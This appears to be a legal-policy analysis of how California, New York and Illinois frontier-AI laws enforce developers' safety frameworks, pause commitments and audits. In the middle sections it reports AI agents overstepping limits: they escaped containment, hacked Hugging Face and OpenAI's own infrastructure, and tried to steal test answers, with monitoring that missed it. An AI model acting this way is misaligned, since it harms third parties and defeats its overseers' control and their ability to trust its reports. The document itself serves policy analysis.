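Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex OpenAI's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. However, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, including one in which it completed 80 percent of simulated network attacks, up from 53 percent for its predecessor.

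OpenAI did not apply the same caution to autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. From these and its own experts' judgment, it concluded that the model had not shown the capability. The Midas Project objected that this evidence could not prove the capability was absent, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

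The other evidence was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multistage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* lists long-horizon planning among the model's persistent weaknesses. OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy may well have been right, but under the watchdog's reading, the company had to demonstrate that conclusion to the standard in its framework before using the model widely.

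### What a court would need to find

To win a penalty for breaking the framework, California's attorney general would have to establish four things.

| Finding | Evidence for the state | OpenAI's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February | SB 53 already required OpenAI to publish one, and its reported reply disputed the clause's meaning, not its legal force | The document also covers voluntary practices that go beyond the law |
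| OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale | OpenAI described a large monitoring system for internal use of its Codex tools | The framework sets no number of users or tasks that counts as large-scale |
| The clause applied without long-range autonomy | The safeguards column contains no such condition | The adjoining column does |
| OpenAI's safeguards fell short | OpenAI conceded that its monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use | A lack of autonomy is an accepted way to meet the standard |

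The case would probably depend on the third finding. OpenAI's concession about its monitoring is unusually helpful to the state, because the system checked the model's actions only after they happened and could not prevent harm. Without the disputed condition, OpenAI would have to rely on its substitute tests of autonomy to show that it had met the standard.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can make decisions without it. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles a dispute over such a decision before a model ships, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside auditor who could raise one.

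A judge would not have to accept the company's interpretation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the state, although a framework is not a contract. They are also reluctant to penalize someone who had no fair warning of what the law required, which would favor OpenAI, but this argument is weaker when the defendant wrote the rule. No court has decided how to read a framework under SB 53.

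The attorney general could instead allege a misleading statement. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", and admitted the gap in its monitoring much later in the document. A reader who stopped at the introduction might have been misled. But OpenAI did disclose the weakness and explain its interpretation, which gives it a reasonable claim to good faith. The same disclosure makes it harder for OpenAI to defend itself against a charge of breaking the framework.

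### Redrafting the clause afterwards

In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. The Midas Project replied that the company should have done this before the release.

A court should judge what OpenAI did in February by the text in force then. A later edit would not cure an earlier breach, although OpenAI could cite it as evidence of what it had always meant. The new wording would settle the question in the company's favor for every later model. A developer that loses an argument about an unclear clause may therefore owe a penalty for past conduct and still get the rule it wanted for later models.

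By calling an edit a clarification, the company can also argue that the edit leaves the meaning unchanged, so it is not material and needs no published justification, even if most readers think it narrows a safeguard.

After redrafting the clause, OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance on May 28, 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its practices, including some "beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* reuses the definitions of High and Critical cybersecurity capability almost word for word, as Tier 2 and Tier 3, but leaves out the disputed safeguard. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

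Anthropic had made the same division between a legal document and a voluntary one five months earlier. OpenAI says the two documents "together" set out its practices, which gives an attorney general some basis for treating both as binding, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, probably has the better argument. A repeat of the February dispute would then be about what counts as an "appropriate" mitigation, which is harder to prove than the meaning of a column in a table.

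### The same weakness in a promise to halt

The Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical capability, until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume once it has written the standards, whether or not the safeguards are working. Another passage requires sufficient safeguards during development, so the better reading is that they must be working first, but a company under commercial pressure could argue for the literal one.

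The condition that triggers the halt is also open to dispute. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Calvin and Johnston thought at least one of the models involved appeared to be Critical. Johnston acknowledged that it was unclear whether the attack met one test for Critical, which requires a model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels". A second test omits that phrase but requires "novel strategies" against "hardened targets", and a company can contest both terms. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

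The models had reportedly worked independently for days, which also weakened OpenAI's defense of its February reading. Even if OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, these models seemed to have that autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote the Preparedness Framework, including its rules for a pause. By then, neither state could easily have enforced the old promise, because the compliance document contains no express promise to halt development. It provides only that OpenAI may approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. An enforcer could argue that development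 must otherwise stop, but would have to infer that commitment from a grant of permission.

More precise wording would make compliance easier to check, but it would not end such disputes, because developers could still contest which models a promise covers. Gallagher describes a framework in which xAI, the developer of Grok, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

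### An attorney general who does not act

When Nolan asked about the complaint in February, the California attorney general's office said it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally answer this way, and the reply does not show that the office ignored the allegation. But it left The Midas Project unable to find out whether anyone was examining the complaint. California later sued OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face incident.

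There would have been reasonable grounds for not suing over GPT-5.3-Codex, but they will apply to almost any breach that comes to light before a disaster. The text was disputed, nobody had been hurt, and the state could win at most $1 million for one violation. A loss in the first case under SB 53 might also have encouraged other developers to defend their own doubtful readings. If the attorney general waits for a clear clause and an obvious victim, developers will learn that they are safer with unclear clauses.

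No California agency can issue a binding interpretation of the clause, so its meaning also stays unsettled without a lawsuit. In practice, OpenAI's reading prevails because OpenAI applies the clause.

### What New York would have added

If the RAISE Act had been in force in February, New York's attorney general could have sued over the same clause without waiting for California. If each attorney general had a 30 percent chance of suing and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would sue would be 51 percent. But both would have read the same table and faced the same defense. If both declined because the wording was too unclear, having a second enforcer would have added almost nothing. New York's law helps more when California's office is short of staff, has other priorities or is reluctant to confront a large local employer.

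A second case could also produce a ruling that California lacks. A New York court's interpretation would not bind California's courts, but OpenAI uses the same models in both states and would find it awkward to follow two interpretations of the same sentence. But a New York ruling for OpenAI would make a California case harder to bring.

DIGIT would have received confidential summaries of OpenAI's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, the subject of the disputed clause. The summaries might have shown which tests OpenAI had relied on to dismiss long-range autonomy, and when. But California's Office of Emergency Services is entitled to similar summaries, and OpenAI had already published its most damaging admission. The summaries would be more useful against a company that had not published such an admission.

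A DIGIT rule defining what it means to describe safeguards "in detail" could have done more. It could require developers to list every condition for a safeguard beside the safeguard itself, and to treat any edit that narrows a safeguard as a material change. OpenAI would then have had to choose between the two readings before it released the model. It would probably have chosen the narrower one, since it says that is what it meant. OpenAI's duty would have been clearer for the attorney general to enforce, but it would have required less of the company. The new compliance document might be easier to challenge under such a rule, because the phrase "appropriate safety mitigations" gives very little detail.

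The Midas Project could not have sued under the RAISE Act either. It could only have sent its complaint to a second attorney general, New York's, who would have had no duty to investigate it or explain a decision not to.

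## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack in which the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. He based the suit on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim that governments have long used against polluters. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, doesn't appear in the complaint's caption or in its opening summary of the state's case, so it is at most secondary to the suit.

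Unlike SB 53, the older laws let a court order a company to change its conduct. They can also apply to promises in any document, including a voluntary safety policy. But to use them, the state must prove deception, unfairness, a danger to the public or a violation of some other law, not just a broken promise.

### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging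 Face found no effect on its customers' other data or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

State officials soon concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Eleven days later, OpenAI published its request for a stronger SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining such incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, which closely matches the attack on Hugging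 Face.

On September 4, SB 53 sponsor Scott Wiener and RAISE Act sponsor Alex Bores joined an Illinois legislator in urging AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Their appeal suggests they did not expect their own laws to be enough.

Bonta announced a formal investigation that month. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same day, he told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later.

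### What the complaint alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and much of the complaint's opening concerns deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed or omitted protections that it builds into its public models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

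According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference helps the state argue that OpenAI misled people about how well it controlled its experiments. That argument is stronger if OpenAI presented the 27 incidents as a full record than if it presented them as examples.

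Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. This claim looks harder to win, because the July attack hit one company and exposed five datasets. Bonta alleges a wider pattern in which OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. The complaint also warns of danger to power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). A court would have to decide whether the risk of worse attacks itself interferes with the public's rights.

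SB 53 could still enter the case through the ban on unlawful practices, which lets the state treat a violation of another statute as unfair competition. If OpenAI broke SB 53, Bonta could use that violation to support his main claim. But a state seeking SB 53's own penalties, which are up to 400 times larger per violation, would normally cite the act in the caption.

### The remedies and OpenAI's response

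Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the cause of the nuisance. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | The developer broke its framework, failed to publish or report something required, or made a prohibited false statement | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Interference with rights that many people share |
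| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | None fixed |
| Can a court order the company to change its conduct? | The act doesn't provide for it | Yes | Yes |

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control and held both defendants responsible for each, they would owe $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted every customer who received a misleading assurance, the total for one million customers would in theory be $5 billion, though a judge could choose a much lower count.

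A court order could affect OpenAI more than the penalty would. If the court barred OpenAI from testing highly capable hacking models until it had adequate containment, the order would work like a pause commitment. It would apply even if OpenAI had never promised to pause, and OpenAI could not remove it by editing its framework.

The judge would have to define adequate containment clearly enough for OpenAI to know whether it was complying. OpenAI could also argue that an order is no longer necessary. In August it said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. Even if Bonta won, an order about containment would not necessarily stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model that was dangerous for other reasons.

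OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Constantin's report that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did gives this some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But a company that deceived its customers can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals had the same weakness. Pusateri's point may matter more when the court decides what safeguards to order, since the court could hardly require a method that nobody has developed.

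Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep doing so. Bonta alleges that the company obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Investigators depend heavily on a company's records when no outsider watched its tests. If OpenAI did withhold records, that would give the state a reason to sue it before its rivals, which complicates Pusateri's complaint of unfair treatment.

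The case is still at an early stage. Six days after filing it, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

The attack on Hugging Face clearly doesn't meet three of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident, because those three require injuries or catastrophic harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, reached the same conclusion and doubted that the attack met the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

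OpenAI probably couldn't rely on the definition's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception, because it had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. Deception would be harder for the state to prove. An agent that slips past a barrier unnoticed has not necessarily deceived anyone, so investigators would want evidence that agents had concealed their activity or given OpenAI false information. The state would also have to connect the attack to a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. It could point to the hundreds of agents that hacked a company for days without human direction as some evidence of that risk, though the limited damage is evidence against it.

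Another event in the complaint may fit the definition better. Bonta alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Agents with that access might be able to interfere with the developer's controls, as the definition describes. If they also deceived OpenAI, this event could have been reportable even though the attack on Hugging Face was not.

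Snow spoke in August, before OpenAI told the attorney general about the 80 incidents, so the state could now reach a different conclusion about some of them. OpenAI would still quote Snow in its defense, at least over Hugging Face. A court would hesitate to penalize a company for not filing a report when an official at the office that receives such reports had said none was due.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. A broader definition would have given the state a right to this information, but it would not have alerted anyone during the attack, because OpenAI's own monitoring apparently missed the escape. The company says it learned what had happened from Hugging Face.

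### Whether the framework duty covered the tests

SB 53's framework duty covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models. So does the duty to send the state summaries of risk assessments, which is quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Testing an unreleased model inside the company is most naturally read as internal use.

This reading is consistent with OpenAI's August request for a specific duty to monitor models in training and evaluation. SB 53 contains no such duty under any interpretation, and holds the company only to whatever its own framework says about those models. OpenAI could therefore have reason to ask for the duty even if the law already covered them.

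OpenAI's framework at the time of the attack, which promised "appropriate safety mitigations", contained little that a court could easily enforce. To win under SB 53, the state would have to prove that OpenAI's containment and monitoring were not appropriate, and that the failure concerned catastrophic risk rather than ordinary cybersecurity.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalizes nearly the same conduct, but the complaint's opening uses the allegation to show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. The state doesn't have to settle which document is the legal framework to make that argument, because a safety policy that OpenAI calls voluntary can mislead customers as easily as a legally required one.

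The Midas Project made a simpler allegation under SB 53 in September. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the commitment is as clear as the watchdog says, an investigator could check the allegation by comparing OpenAI's framework with its publications. That would be much easier than judging whether a safeguard was appropriate, and the allegation would be a better first test of SB 53 than the Hugging Face attack.

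### What the choice of claims means for a pause commitment

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws even if he thought OpenAI had violated SB 53. They allow a court to order changes, and they don't require him to prove catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law also makes deception easier to prove, because the state needs to show only that the public was likely to be misled. SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

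These advantages would also apply to some broken pause commitments. If a company advertised a promise to stop training at a certain threshold and secretly trained past it, the state could sue for deception, even if the promise was in a voluntary policy or a chief executive's essay. The state would have a much weaker case if the company openly withdrew the promise first, as Anthropic did in February.

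SB 53 is more useful when a company breaks a promise that few customers knew about and nobody gets hurt. The state might struggle to prove deception or a public nuisance, but it could show that the company had violated its published framework. It could then sue over that violation as an unlawful practice under the older Unfair Competition Law and ask the court to order the company to keep its promise. OpenAI or any other defendant would object that the legislature had provided only fines for breaking a framework, and the state would have to overcome that objection to get the order.

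California would then have much the same power that section 63(12) may give New York's attorney general, and a developer could also escape it by amending its framework during the lawsuit. New York's older statutes therefore give it less of an enforcement advantage over California than a comparison of SB 53 and the RAISE Act alone would suggest.

Some private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, although they cannot seek penalties under SB 53. Four nonprofits sued under the Unfair Competition Law in November, seeking to halt frontier AI development (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

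Bonta can also hold OpenAI to a binding agreement he signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. *Politico* reported this in September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company can rewrite its own framework, but it normally needs the other party's consent to change an agreement, so a pause commitment would be much harder to abandon in an agreement. But an attorney general can rarely obtain such an agreement, because the company has to need something from the state, as OpenAI did when it restructured.

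### What New York could do that Florida cannot

Florida has no equivalent of SB 53, yet it sued OpenAI five months before California did. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the suit, which concerns harm from ChatGPT, on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed and profit ahead of users' safety, ignored expert warnings and falsely told users that the product was safe. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida seeks damages, the surrender of profits, a court order and up to $10,000 per violation.

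Uthmeier didn't need a frontier AI law because he could point to users the product had allegedly harmed or misled. He would have a much harder time with a company that quietly continued a training run it had promised to stop. Florida law doesn't require the company to follow a safety framework, so he would have to find a Floridian the broken promise had deceived or injured, or show that the run endangered the public.

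New York's attorney general will not need such a person for violations on or after January 1, 2027. Breaking a promise in the framework the law requires is enough for a penalty if the model falls within the RAISE Act's territorial scope. The office could also start with the company's published framework and any summaries DIGIT had shared, while Florida would have to investigate for itself what the company had promised and done. The RAISE Act does not apply to the July attack, which New York could pursue only under other laws.

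If a similar attack happened in 2027, New York would probably not receive an incident report either, because it copied California's definition. But DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to require developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to another organization's computers. OpenAI would find such a rule hard to oppose after asking California to cover the same conduct.

That rule would also help enforce a well-drafted pause commitment. If a company's framework promised to stop testing any model that escaped containment, the state would know from the report that the company had to stop. The attorney general could then ask whether it had, while the tests might still be running. In California, Bonta learned the number of escapes only after opening an investigation.

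## Illinois's audit law and the bills to strengthen New York's

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance each year. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, has proposed one bill that would require a similar audit in New York and another that would set minimum standards for frameworks.

Audits would make a broken pause commitment much more likely to be discovered. They would do little to stop a developer from deleting the commitment first, which only minimum standards could prevent.

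### What Illinois SB 315 requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modeled in significant part on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must create, implement, publish and annually update a framework. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework covers much the same topics as those required in California and New York, including risks from internal use.

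Illinois's penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). Unlike the RAISE Act, the Illinois act also protects whistleblowers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). New York's attorney general relies on DIGIT to forward such reports.

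Illinois's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later. So throughout 2027, New York will be the only state besides California that can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework.

The main new requirement in Illinois's act is an annual audit. California lawmakers added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, according to CSIS, and New York's legislature dropped its own. An Illinois developer must keep the unredacted audit report while it deploys the model and for five years afterward, publish a redacted version, and send copies to the emergency agency and the attorney general, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026). Hoodline reports that the audits start in 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI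 Safety Law* (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* both give January 1, 2028.

### How audits change the odds

A company that secretly trains a model past the point where it promised to stop leaves records of when the model crossed that threshold and when training ended. Outsiders are now unlikely to see those records unless an employee comes forward or an attorney general is already suspicious, but an auditor can routinely ask for them.

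Suppose that such a breach has a 10 percent chance of coming to light without audits and a 60 percent chance with them. Suppose also that each attorney general who learns of it has a 30 percent chance of suing, independently of the others. The chance of at least one lawsuit would then be:

| Attorneys general able to sue | Without audits | With audits |
|---|---|---|
| California | 3% | 18% |
| California and New York | 5% | 31% |
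| California and Illinois | 5% | 31% |
| California, Illinois and New York | 7% | 39% |

With invented figures, adding New York to California raises the chance of a lawsuit by about 2 percentage points if there are no audits. Once Illinois has both its audits and its own attorney general, adding New York raises it by about 9 points. At the same odds of suing, New York's contribution grows if audits raise the chance of discovery from 10 percent to more than about 14 percent.

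DIGIT's summaries of internal use would also matter less, because an auditor sees the records behind them. New York's attorney general would matter more, because a developer will probably publish one framework for all three states. If an Illinois auditor found that the developer had broken that framework, the finding would be strong evidence in New York too. The estimate of 9 points may be too high, though, because the three attorneys general would be looking at the same finding, and two of them might leave the case to Illinois.

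A yearly audit also comes too late to stop most breaches. A developer that trained past its stopping point in February 2028 could release the model in June and not receive the auditor's criticism until the following winter. The audit would expose the company to a penalty and perhaps embarrassment, but the company would already have earned months of revenue from the model.

Audits could also give developers another reason to write vague frameworks and put firm promises in voluntary policies, which the auditor does not have to examine.

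### S10373: a yearly check on compliance

Gounardes's audit bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), partly addresses vague frameworks. It would require each large frontier developer to hire a third-party verifier every year to report on four matters:

- whether the developer complied with its framework, including any instances in which it did not
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can properly assess compliance
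- whether the developer's redactions were lawful
- whether its statements to the public or to officials about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifier's findings.

The requirement to identify unclear passages could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a verifier had already pointed out that OpenAI's misalignment clause could be read two ways, the company could not have said on the day of release that it had only recently noticed the ambiguity. But the bill would not make a developer fix an unclear passage.

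The check on public statements would also cover those made outside the framework. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay in an essay, which neither state's framework duty covers. If a verifier found that training began on a date that contradicted the essay, it would have to record the conflict in the report.

Verifiers would get everything the developer had sent to DIGIT, unredacted versions of its published documents, and any other material reasonably necessary for the assessment. They would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing. DIGIT and the attorney general could inspect the full report on request, but the bill would exempt it from the public records law. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the report automatically, though New York's attorney general could easily request every report because so few companies would be covered.

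The bill would take effect 30 days after becoming law, but not before the RAISE Act does. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other and the fee did not depend on the result. DIGIT would have until July 1, 2028, to write rules on accreditation, access and the contents of reports. From January 1, 2029, developers could use only accredited verifiers. Violations would carry the RAISE Act's existing penalties.

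### S10456: minimum standards for frameworks

The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would order DIGIT to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028, requiring developers' frameworks to meet minimum standards "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would have to consider industry practice, national and international standards, and other states' laws, and consult academics, civil society, the attorney general and developers. It would then have to review the standards every year in light of new science, new capabilities and any critical safety incidents.

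The two bills have different effects when a developer deletes a pause commitment. Suppose DIGIT's standards require every framework to bar the release of a model above a biological-weapons threshold until an outside team has confirmed the safeguards. A company deletes that clause on March 9 and releases such a model, untested, on March 10.

Under S10373 alone, the verifier would compare the release with the amended framework and probably find that the company had complied. The verifier's report might mention the deletion, but the company already has to publish it. Under S10456, the amended framework would be unlawful because it would fall below the minimum standard. The RAISE Act already penalizes a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so the bill would not need a new penalty.

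S10456 would also strengthen the attorney general's older power to seek an injunction under section 63(12). At present, a developer could probably avoid an injunction by removing the promise during the lawsuit. If the standards required the promise, a court could order the company to restore it, which would then bar the company from continuing to offer the untested model.

The bill's reference to "unreasonable levels" of risk resembles the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases that New York repealed in March. S10456 addresses much of Hochul's complaint that the original bill lacked specificity, because DIGIT would have to write the standards before anyone could violate them. It would also strengthen DIGIT's position under *Boreali v. Axelrod*, since the legislature itself would have told the office to limit catastrophic risk. Developers could still object that "unreasonable" gives the office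 too little guidance on a large policy question.

But S10456 does not mention pausing. DIGIT could satisfy it by requiring certain tests and a documented decision, which would leave a developer free to delete its pause commitment. Even a strict standard would leave the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

A common standard would weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its own commitment, which was that a company that pauses alone loses ground to less careful rivals. That reason would still partly hold, because low-revenue startups and many foreign developers fall below the $500 million threshold.

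Neither bill is law. The Senate sent both to its Committee on Internet and Technology in May 2026. The New York State Assembly's version of the audit bill, *A. 11636* (2026), went to the Committee on Science and Technology on July 29. Bills that do not pass by the end of December lapse with the legislature's two-year term, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

### California's order and OpenAI's request

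California has been considering both audits and minimum standards. Newsom's two auditor laws do not oblige any developer to hire an auditor, and neither does the order he issued on September 18, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It told state agencies to recommend, by November 16, whether the law should require:

- independent verification organizations that work inside large developers' labs
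- independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- reports of a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

Verifiers working inside the labs would help enforce a training pause more than the Illinois audit would. They could learn within days that a training run had continued past its stopping point, while the state still had time to seek an order against it.

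The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, went further. They included a proposal that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. This is California's counterpart to S10456 and could likewise restrict a developer's freedom to delete a pause commitment. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wanted developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The panel would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

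Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He said that trust must come from "verification, not pinky promises", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). His position on minimum standards is less clear.

OpenAI's August request to strengthen SB 53 was narrower than these recommendations. Its proposed duty to monitor models in training would help the state learn of a model that escaped during a forbidden training run, but each developer could still freely rewrite its framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports independent assessments under rules harmonized across governments. Support from a leading developer makes audit requirements easier to enact than in 2025, when opposition helped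 remove them from both states' bills.

### Shutdown requirements

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill containing a kill switch, and CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, found that the measure no longer had significant support. Newsom's September order revived the idea, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Three days after the order, Hochul followed California's lead and raised a kill switch for New York, according to Edwards (2026) in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*. In November she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

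"Kill switch" can mean a legal requirement that each developer show it can shut its models down, or state authority to order a shutdown. California's panel recommended both, with the state stepping in when a company refuses to contain a dangerous model.

A shutdown power would not depend on what a developer had promised, so a company could not escape it by editing its framework. But it is a poor substitute for a pause commitment, which is supposed to apply before an emergency. Officials might have no grounds to act against a model that has crossed a biological-weapons threshold but has not yet harmed anyone. Shutting down one model also would not necessarily stop the developer from training the next one.

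### Objections and replies

New York's original bill lost its audit requirement partly because of concerns about cost. Those concerns are less persuasive for companies of this size, since even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest company covered 1 percent of its revenue. The developer would also have to give up engineers' time and let outsiders see valuable secrets, so S10373 requires DIGIT to write rules protecting them. A bigger problem is that the audit could cost more than the fine for skipping it. Under S10373, a developer facing a $5 million audit could refuse it, pay at most $1 million for the first violation and save at least $4 million, unless the attorney general also obtained a court order.

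Finding good auditors may be harder than paying them. The work requires people who understand both frontier models and corporate compliance, and few organizations have them. Those that do depend on a handful of clients. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs will keep working with them.

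S10373 only partly deals with that pressure. It bans fees that depend on the result and lets DIGIT restrict verifiers' staff from taking jobs with a developer, but the developer still chooses who gets the next year's contract. California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would remove most of the incentive to please the client. It also recommended licenses that the state could revoke. The delays, until 2028 in Illinois and until 2029 for accreditation in New York, give new auditors some time to train.

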